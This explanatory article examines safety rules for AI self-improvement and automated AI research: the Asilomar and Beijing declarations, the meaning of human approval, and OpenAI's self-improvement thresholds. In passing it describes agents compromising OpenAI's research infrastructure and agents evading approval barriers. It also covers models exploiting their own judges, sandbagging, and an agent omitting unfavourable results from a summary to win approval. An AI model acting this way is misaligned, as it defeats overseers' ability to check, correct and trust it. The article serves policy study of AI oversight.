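# Safety requirements for AI self-improvement and automated AI research

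## What automated AI research is and why it might need its own rules

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and engineering. That work includes writing and debugging code, gathering data, designing training procedures, running experiments and choosing the next experiment. The leading developers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), now use their own models for a large part of this work. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work. No developer reports having reached that point, though some say it is not far off. Scientists, companies and governments have proposed or adopted safeguards specifically for that situation.

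In 1964 the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an explainer by the Associated Press, reports that some companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any use of AI to help build models, and others only to AI that does the whole job alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the news agency that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which meets the loose definition. Under the strict definition, which Anthropic adopts, a system must design and develop its own successor autonomously, and that has not happened. Almost everything a regulator might care about falls between the two definitions, so a rule that uses the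 term without defining it would leave much of its scope unclear.

People also use "self-improvement" for three activities that have little in common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers on the subject and criticizes the field's vocabulary for hiding the differences.

A system can change itself while it is running, without producing a new model. It may revise its own draft, adjust its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) during a session, or rewrite the prompts, tools and memory around the model that make it an agent. A revised draft disappears when the task ends, but changes to tools and memory can accumulate indefinitely.

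A model can also help train its successor by writing training data, grading the answers the successor learns from, or building simulated tasks for it to practise on. One employee of a leading developer described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand such practice environments, far more than he could have made alone. The effects of this work persist in the successor's weights.

Finally, a company's research can go faster because its staff use AI, even if the model does nothing more than fix a broken computing cluster. A single company can do all of these at once, but a different check suits each: watching the running system, inspecting the training process, or measuring the company's rate of progress.

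Across all these cases, Chen and colleagues also ask in their survey who approves each improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic test may approve changes while people audit the results, or nobody may check. Nearly all the published work uses the second arrangement, with a fixed outside test and a human auditor. They see most of the danger in systems that could also rewrite the test used to judge whether they have improved. They concede that the most advanced work happens inside large companies, and that outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish.

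### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. The 80% figure covers only production code and is probably low, because some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But a count of lines doesn't measure how important the code is or show who decided it should be written. Anthropic's typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

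Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No kind of work reached full autonomy, but more than 90% were rated "collaborates" or higher.

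The index's weak point is that Claude both described and graded the work, so any bias in how the model judges its own kind of work directly affects the index. The sample also misses work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation about which line of research to drop. The index measures who does the work, not how fast or how well the research goes. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, to monitor such numbers.

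In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, the company reported in *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites a later OpenAI figure, an elevenfold rise in agent-workdays per researcher over five months. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the total includes agents launched by other agents and agents running in parallel, so the 3.1 figure means 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, not that one agent did three days' research. The measure counts all running time equally, whether or not the agent produces anything useful.

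OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI reports that over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models).

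None of these numbers measures the rate of progress, meaning how fast measured AI capabilities rise per year. Researchers may work several times faster while the field advances only a little faster, because experiments still need computing power and somebody still has to choose among them. Researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up carries through to progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI, a figure the company thinks is somewhat high. Anthropic has also estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very hard to believe, and guesses that staff working five times faster would be enough.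 If that guess is right, the poll result, taken at face value, would mean that the rate of progress has already come close to doubling. The outside evaluator METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their historical rate.

### Three reasons for special safeguards

Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. There are three arguments for further safety requirements when those models do AI research.

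One concern is that progress could outrun testing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters. Participants expected automation to make research harder for people to read and leave them less time to read it, while competition pushes every company to automate as fast as it can. There is already some evidence for the milder part of this forecast. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer check every change. When the company went back over the bugs that had led to earlier claude.ai incidents, it found that this reviewer would have stopped only about one in three.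 OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace with capabilities.

The next argument is that flaws can pass from one model to its successor. Suppose a model that grades training answers slightly prefers confident answers to correct ones. A successor that learns from those grades picks up the preference, and may then grade answers for the model after it. Anthropic raises the general possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models (pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend) could compound over generations, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Several of the CSET participants worried that a model with unwanted goals could deliberately use the research process to advance them. Toner and colleagues call that concern speculative, which seems fair. Researchers have observed narrower problems. Chen and colleagues describe training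 loops in which a model learns to exploit its own judge, winning better marks without doing better work. One can reasonably infer from cases like these that such faults would build up across several generations of commercial models, but the process would be hard to notice if the tools used to inspect the models came from the same line.

The remaining argument for separate rules is that dangerous capability can exist inside a company before any release. Automated AI research can create risk through internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model before or without public release, because companies put new models to work on research before the public sees them. Most product-safety thinking treats release as the moment when risk begins. OpenAI took two measures in the summer of 2026 that illustrate the problem. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the service on which it was training models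 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Both events happened during development, and the public learned of these measures from OpenAI's own account in September. Toner and colleagues imagine a large acceleration taking place in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems begin to act in the world.

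### How far automation could go

The weight these arguments deserve depends on how far automation goes, and participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about that. Toner and colleagues describe four possible futures.

In the "explosion" picture, AI does a growing share of the research and the gain compounds: a boost of perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold and more, as faster progress removes each bottleneck in turn. In the "fizzle" version automation spreads just as widely, but each further improvement costs more effort than the last one saved, and capabilities level off early. A third picture takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

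1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 80% of the work is automated, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole only five times faster, because humans still have to do the other 20%. With 95% automated, the limit is twenty times. The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on whether humans keep some fixed share of the work or the automated share, *p*, gradually approaches one. In the last picture, the "expanding pie", the human share isn't fixed. As AI takes over old tasks, researchers keep discovering new kinds of contribution that only they can make, and they stay central even if progress is very fast.

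Judgement about what to work on is the part of research most likely to remain hard to automate. Anthropic tested this judgement using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had steered a session down an unhelpful path. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestions with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. However, Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. In a separate trial, agents given an open problem in AI safety recovered 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, while two human researchers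 recovered 23% in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Models are plainly getting better at small, local judgements, but the two camps disagree about whether this will grow into judgement about what to work on.

More data may not settle the argument because, as Toner and colleagues noticed, each side can fit the other's evidence into its own view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress saw a limit on general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress saw poor software that somebody would soon fix. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks could mean that progress is accelerating or only that the easy tasks were automated first. The 2026 figures make it difficult to maintain that AI is a marginal tool in AI research, but a jump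 from under 1% to 26% in six months could precede either explosive progress or a plateau.

Workshop participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI research became fully automated. Some thought that systems capable of this would be good at nearly everything else too. Others expected a lag, because work in biology or manufacturing needs its own data and slow trial and error in the physical world. A lag would give governments time to respond. Despite these disagreements, participants broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios are possible and justify preparing now.

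### Thresholds, if-then commitments and security levels

This uncertainty has led developers to make conditional promises. A capability threshold is a level of ability or effect at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. In an if-then commitment, the developer promises to apply a particular safeguard if a model reaches the threshold, or to hold back until it can. People who disagree about whether a danger will ever arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and developers have to do little if it doesn't. Several companies' safety policies include automated AI research among their thresholds. In its April 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI warned of a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D", as reported by Buntz (2025) in *OpenAI framework*.

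Such a commitment depends on how well its "if" condition can be measured. A developer can test a model before release to see whether it could help make a biological weapon, but a threshold for automated research may concern a whole company's rate of progress. Changes in that rate show up late and have several possible causes, including more computing power. The developer usually also decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

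The "then" often includes protection against theft, which is commonly measured on a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The scale has five security levels, each describing the attackers from whom a developer should be able to protect its model weights. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professional but opportunistic hackers. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Security level 4 (SL4) is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking organisations, and level 5 their top-priority operations. Theft matters more than usual when a model can do AI research, because the thief also gains a research workforce. The scale only grades defences against people who want to take the weights, so a company could reach a high level without learning anything about whether its own model is doing the research honestly.

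## Two declarations: Asilomar in 2017 and Beijing in 2024

Scientists asked for special safeguards on self-improving AI before any company used its models for much of its research. In January 2017, a conference at Asilomar, California, adopted 23 principles, one of them on recursive self-improvement. In March 2024, after a meeting in Beijing, 25 scientists, executives and policy experts signed a list of five "red lines", the first of which concerns systems that copy or improve themselves. Neither document is binding, but anyone who writes a binding rule will also have to decide what counts as self-improvement and what a person must do to stay in charge of it.

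### How the Asilomar principles came about

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised the Asilomar conference. Principle 22 of its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concerns AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Under the principle, such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

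The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers reviewed existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and condensed it into draft principles. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, wrote new ones, and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

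Such a high bar favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and agreed with principle 19, which warns against assuming upper limits on what AI will be able to do. But he disliked that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was close, and said he worried much more about lost jobs.

More than 800 people had signed by the end of January 2017, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The well-known academic researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, as did research leaders at OpenAI, Facebook and Apple. GeekWire remarked at the time that the last two principles, on self-improvement and superintelligence, sounded like science fiction. The total eventually reached 5,720 signatories, of whom 1,797 were AI or robotics researchers.

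In 2018, both houses of California's legislature adopted a resolution endorsing the list, introduced by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley, with no votes against. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) supports the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, but creates no duty, agency or penalty. A nearly identical resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), passed the Assembly 74–0 in August 2023 but stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The staff analysis for the Assembly hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), recommends using the principles for policy on facial recognition, licence-plate readers and automated decision tools, and reprints principle 22 without comment.

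### What principle 22 covers

The words "designed to" make Principle 22 depend on a system's purpose. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018), a critique from the Federation of German Scientists, describes an AI that keeps rewriting its own program code. The principle plainly covers a machine built to do that.

It is much less clear that the principle covers the models that now do AI research. Claude and the GPT models are general products, which customers use to write letters and fix spreadsheets. A company could truthfully say that it designed the model to be useful and that AI research is one use among many. On that reading, the principle doesn't cover most of today's automated research. One could reply that the "system" is the whole arrangement of model, tools, computing power and instructions to find better training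 methods, and that a company that puts these together has designed the system for improvement, whatever the model alone was for. This reading better fits the evident worry behind the principle, but the wording doesn't settle which reading is right, or whether a model that improves its successor is improving itself.

"Quality" presumably refers to self-improvement and "quantity" to self-replication, so the rule would also cover a program that makes endless copies of itself without getting any better. "Could lead to" means the rule can apply before any acceleration has happened. "Rapidly" is harder to interpret because it needs a comparison, and AI was already improving fast before AI systems did any of the research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve at about twice their historical rate. One reader might call that rapid, while another might reserve the word for progress measured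 in weeks.

Principle 22 says these systems must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Only three of the 23 principles contain the word "must", and nearly all the others use "should", so the drafters meant this one to be firm. However, they did not specify who imposes the measures, whether they have to be in place before the system runs, or how strict they have to be. A government licence would qualify, but so might a locked-down server or a weekly meeting. Under Principle 6, on safety in general, systems should be safe, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Principle 22 has no such phrase, so an outsider would have nothing to check, and a developer could endorse it in full without changing its practices.

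A general model that principle 22 does not cover would still come under principle 21, which calls for "planning and mitigation efforts" in proportion to a risk's expected impact. Bartosch and colleagues object that proportionate efforts can still fail.

### The complaint of self-regulation

Bartosch and colleagues prefer principle 22 to principle 21 and call its wording appropriate to the subject. They object that it allows the development of self-improving AI as long as safeguards exist, and that the drafters never considered a ban, though they concede that someone would probably ignore one. They also criticize the principles as a whole for using many undefined terms, which raises the question of who has the right to define them.

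They also criticize the 90% rule, under which a restriction needed 90% support to make the Asilomar list. They argue that under the European Union's precautionary principle, which calls for preventive action against serious harm even while the evidence is incomplete, the technology should need 90% approval instead. The figure is rhetorical, since the precautionary principle contains no such percentage and nobody at Asilomar was voting on whether to permit anything. But they are right that the procedure put the burden of persuasion on those who wanted limits.

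Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, compare the 2017 conference with an earlier one at Asilomar. In 1975 about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met there to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from one organism into another. They had already voluntarily stopped the riskier experiments, and agreed on containment rules under which the work could resume. Blue and Hogan point out that publicly funded researchers led the 1975 effort, whereas the people and institutions behind the 2017 principles had a financial stake in AI. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of self-government. The 2017 conference was also invitation-only. The public could read the results but had no say in the agenda, and prominent critics of existing AI systems,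 such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. Blue and Hogan argue that talk of distant catastrophe distracted from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination.

The charge of self-interest fits principle 22 well, because research leaders from the companies that would have to apply the "strict measures" endorsed a rule that lets those companies choose the measures. The charge of distraction is less convincing now, at least for this principle, because Anthropic estimates that its own model leads about a quarter of the company's research and development.

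Defenders reply that a broad principle has to come first and the detail can follow. The institute presented the list as the start of a discussion. When California adopted its resolution, the Future of Life Institute conceded in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations", and defended them as a framework of values that policymakers and researchers could share. Even Bartosch and colleagues call them an "excellent starting point". The 1975 meeting lends this defence some support, since within about a year the US National Institutes of Health had turned the scientists' recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. But those guidelines had force because the biologists depended on the agency for money. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, and no comparable body was ready to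 work out what principle 22 meant. The defence assumes that somebody will supply the detail later, and the Beijing statement was one attempt to do so, seven years on.

### The Beijing red line

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio and Russell started them in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University. The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024.

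Under the first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". The line also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The other four red lines concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about how likely a system is to cross one of the other lines.

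The participant list on the dialogues' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks 25 people as signatories of the Beijing statement. They include Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed, but no head of a leading Western developer did. The reverse was true at Asilomar, where support from American and British companies was strong. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

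Principle 22 allows self-improving AI if somebody takes precautions, while the Beijing line prohibits it unless a person approves and helps. Unlike principle 22, the Beijing line applies regardless of what a system was designed to do, so it covers a general model as soon as the model can do what the line forbids. It also mentions new AI systems, which closes the gap over successor models. It sets no condition about speed and, taken literally, covers even tiny improvements. For example, an agent that tidies its own memory files to work better tomorrow has arguably improved itself. The signatories surely had something larger in mind, but they set no lower limit.

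The Beijing signatories said more about enforcement than the Asilomar drafters did. They wanted governments to require registration of AI models and training runs above certain sizes or capabilities. They also wanted countries to make market access depend on whether an international audit found that a developer's home regulations met global standards. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also called for methods to make the red lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them, which implies that such methods did not yet exist.

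### One change to a training recipe

Suppose an agent at an AI company is working on the next model's training recipe, which consists of the data mix, the schedule and the rules for scoring answers. The agent runs 200 small experiments and proposes giving more weight to one kind of practice problem. An engineer receives a one-page summary with a graph and clicks "approve", and the change goes into the next model.

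Principle 22 may not apply. If the agent runs on a general model, the company can say that it never designed the model to improve itself. But if the "system" is the whole research set-up, the principle probably does apply, because a series of such changes could lead to rapid gains even if this one doesn't. The company must then have strict measures in place, though it is free to count one engineer's click as a strict measure.

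The Beijing line fits the case better. The successor is a new AI system of similar or greater ability, and the agent helped create it, though it is uncertain how much an agent must contribute to count as "creating" a model when hundreds of people and agents work on it. The engineer's click is explicit approval, but the line also requires assistance, and the agent had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the code. If the engineer contributed only the click, the company has crossed the line on a strict reading, because a person who only consents hasn't helped. A looser reading would count supplying the computers as assistance, but then the assistance requirement adds almost nothing.

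The words "be able to" matter even more, because they cover what the system could do as well as what it did. Suppose the agent had the access rights to edit the recipe and start the training run even if the engineer refused. Then it was able to improve its successor without approval, and the company crossed the line even though the engineer said yes. To comply, the company needs a technical barrier that blocks changes until a person approves them. An outsider with access could test part of this by refusing a proposal and checking whether the change is made anyway. The barrier would also have to withstand an agent that tries to get around it, which is a realistic worry after OpenAI's agents compromised its own research infrastructure in July 2026.

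An even stricter reading would be that no system should have the skill to build its equal, even if safeguards stop it from using that skill. The organisers' summary leans towards this reading, since it describes the scientists as wanting to prohibit the development of AI that can autonomously replicate or improve. But then humans would have little left to approve, so the reading in terms of access makes better sense of the exception for human approval.

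### What counts as human approval

A year after the Beijing meeting, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Several of them worked for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, so this was close to an acknowledgment by the line's own sponsors. They proposed four minimum safeguards to define such approval more clearly. One that bears directly on approval is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, even when agents do the work. They also said that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

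The engineer in the example doesn't meet that standard, because the summary and the graph both came from the agent that proposed the change. If the agent left out an experiment in which the new recipe made the model more likely to flatter its users, the engineer would approve the recipe without knowing about that effect. The red line on deception gives only partial protection, because it covers systems that consistently mislead people about whether they might cross the other lines. It doesn't cover an agent that exaggerates the benefits of its own idea or makes an unintentional mistake.

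This gets worse as the number of proposals grows. An engineer who receives 400 in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The obvious remedy is to have another model review the proposals first, as Anthropic already does with changes to its code. If the engineer then approves whatever that model passes, a person is still formally in charge and the approval is still "explicit", but it is not very reassuring because the model is deciding which proposals go ahead.

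The Beijing statement also doesn't specify what the person has to approve. It could be each change, each training run or the finished successor. It could even be a standing instruction, such as a manager telling a group of agents to improve the training recipe. The agents could make a thousand changes in a week, all with explicit approval that the manager gave before anyone knew what the changes would be. Approving every change separately has a different problem, because a thousand changes that each look harmless can add up to a model that nobody would have agreed to build. A workable rule would probably need a check on individual changes that affect safety and a separate decision, based on fresh tests, before the successor does any research.

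To judge whether approvals were meaningful, an outsider would need more than a record of them, such as what the reviewer saw, how long the reviewer spent on it, and how often reviewers said no. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the agents' proposals were excellent or that nobody was reading them. Planting a few deliberately bad proposals would help distinguish the two. Companies could collect all of this evidence now, but neither declaration requires them to.

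The Beijing signatories also did not specify who must give approval, so it could come from a junior engineer with a deadline or a safety team with the power to stop the run. The scientists next met in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from that meeting, says developers must demonstrate to the authorities in their own country that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the most recent statement mainly concerns AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and mentions loss of control over autonomous systems as one of the broader challenges ahead.

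## OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on the most severe risks from its models, sets a numerical threshold for rapid self-improvement, which the Asilomar and Beijing declarations do not. If AI makes OpenAI's research five times as fast as it was in 2024 and keeps it at that speed for several months, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has not announced that any model has reached that level, but in November 2026 it released its first model at the level below.

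### How self-improvement became a separate category

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled "beta", on 18 December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, that version limited a model's deployment or development according to its risk level and created a Safety Advisory Group. Self-improvement was then part of a broader category called "Model Autonomy".

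Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, divides that category into three. Self-improvement is now a "Tracked Category", like biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity, so OpenAI sets thresholds for it and measures it with each major release. The other two are "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. One is the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction, and the other is the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown. An agent that could copy itself across the internet without approval would cross the Beijing red line, but it would not reach OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds unless it could also speed up research.

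To qualify for tracking, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI justified the split by citing the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". A risk that is hard to track fits awkwardly in a category that has to be measurable, and much of the later criticism concerns this mismatch.

The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards for each model and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation without outside approval, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

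Version 2 still appears to be in force in December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy on complying with Californian and European law, but still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new policy leaves the Preparedness Framework to cover practices that go beyond legal requirements. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a replacement. In September it was still using version 2's definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word, and its November ratings use version 2's levels.

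### What High and Critical require

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI treats this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, the company wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the next threshold.

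The requirement at High is narrower than that aim. The framework's self-improvement entry requires only security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs the same controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It is strange that the self-improvement entry doesn't require safeguards against misalignment, because a model that helps every researcher in the company is already in large-scale internal use. The Research Categories partly fill this gap. For a model rated High in any tracked category, they call for a report on safeguards against misalignment and evidence that the safeguards would hold if the model tried to undermine them.

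The Critical threshold is a model "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is that the model causes "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". OpenAI's example is a generation in just four weeks. The company must sustain this pace "for several months".

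When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not contain such a standard, so development would stop by default. To resume, OpenAI would need both to write the standard and to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release.

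The entry does not specify what has to stop. "Further development" could mean training that model, training any successor, or using the finished model for research as well. If agents have already made the company's research five times faster, pausing their training but continuing to use them would not slow the research much.

### Thirty months of progress in six

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay about version 2, objects that both indicators come too late. For the lagging indicator the point is a matter of arithmetic. If research runs at *s* times its 2024 pace for *m* months, the company makes *s* × *m* months of progress by the 2024 standard. OpenAI does not define "several months". Taking it as six gives

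5 × 6 = 30 months

of progress before the company has to declare the line crossed. The essay rounds this up to about three years. OpenAI's own example leads to the same result. A generation that takes four weeks at fivefold speed would have taken 20 weeks in 2024. Six months, or 26 weeks, at the new pace would bring six and a half generations, which would have needed 130 weeks before. Each of those models could have helped train the next before anyone had to stop.

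If "several" means three months, the total falls to 15 months of progress. But the calculation leaves out the progress made while research accelerates to fivefold speed, and it assumes that the pace then stays constant, which the essay's author doubts. Three months at five times the old pace and three more at ten times would add up to 45 months of progress. A company that levelled off at four times the old pace would never meet the lagging indicator, even though it would make four years of progress every year. Anthropic chose a doubling for its own threshold.

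The leading indicator is the natural answer to this objection, since a superhuman research agent would trigger the halt as soon as OpenAI recognised it. The essay dismisses this answer because a model that outdoes the best human researchers would already be too capable for its arrival to serve as an early warning. That seems too quick. A shortage of computing power might delay a fivefold speedup in research for some time after such a model appeared, and the halt would then come early enough to be useful.

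The leading indicator has a different gap, which follows from Amdahl's law. Suppose agents take over 84% of a company's research work and do it 20 times faster, while humans keep the remaining 16%, including the choice of what to investigate. The whole process then goes about five times faster. No single agent needs to be a superhuman scientist for this to happen, so the leading indicator might never apply, and OpenAI would have only the lagging one. Humans would also still be doing essential work, which doesn't fit the description of Critical as fully automated research.

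Other parts of the framework could stop a company like this sooner, because more capable models also tend to be better at hacking and biology, which have their own Critical thresholds. In 2026 OpenAI reached Critical for cybersecurity before it had released any model rated High for self-improvement. But OpenAI says it worries that self-improvement will lead to new risks faster than its oversight can identify them, and a cybersecurity threshold covers only one risk that OpenAI has already thought of.

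### Whether anyone could tell

The essay's other main criticism is that nobody could say with confidence when OpenAI had crossed a threshold. OpenAI gives one example of a "generational" improvement but no measure for deciding whether a later step is equivalent, and no test for a "superhuman research-scientist agent". One advantage of the fixed 2024 baseline is that the company can't redefine normal progress each year as research gets faster. But the model must *cause* the speed-up, so OpenAI would have to separate the model's effect from that of any new data centres.

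*OpenAI's red line* illustrates how poor the measurements are with an Epoch AI estimate of how long better algorithms take to double the efficiency of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a threefold range, and gains from later stages of training are even harder to measure. The essay goes a little too far in concluding that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the uncertainty. If the 2024 rate and the new rate were both this uncertain, and the errors were independent, a measured fivefold speed-up could really be anything from about twofold to elevenfold. OpenAI could probably tell that research had accelerated sharply, but not whether the true speed-up was fourfold or sixfold, and the decision to halt depends on that difference.

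The essay proposes replacing the threshold with a capability test run by an independent body. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The proposal is to halt when this reaches two months, roughly what a good researcher needs to produce a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, though the essay acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. A time horizon would be far easier to check than a "generation", provided that METR could build enough two-month tasks and find people to do them for comparison. But it would measure only what one model can do, and a company with thousands of less capable agents could accelerate its research well before any model reached two months.

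OpenAI also judges its own compliance. For the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research tested it for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *OpenAI's red line* found no outside evaluator for self-improvement, the only tracked category without one. Self-improvement is harder for outsiders to evaluate because they would need the company's records of experiments, staff time and computing power to judge the speed of its research, whereas they can test hacking skills with access to the model alone. OpenAI could still give outside evaluators access to those records.

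OpenAI has now begun to let some outside evaluators work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to do so, in a secure environment and under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Their assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's summary does not mention the speed of research or the self-improvement rating, although evaluators on site would be well placed to examine both.

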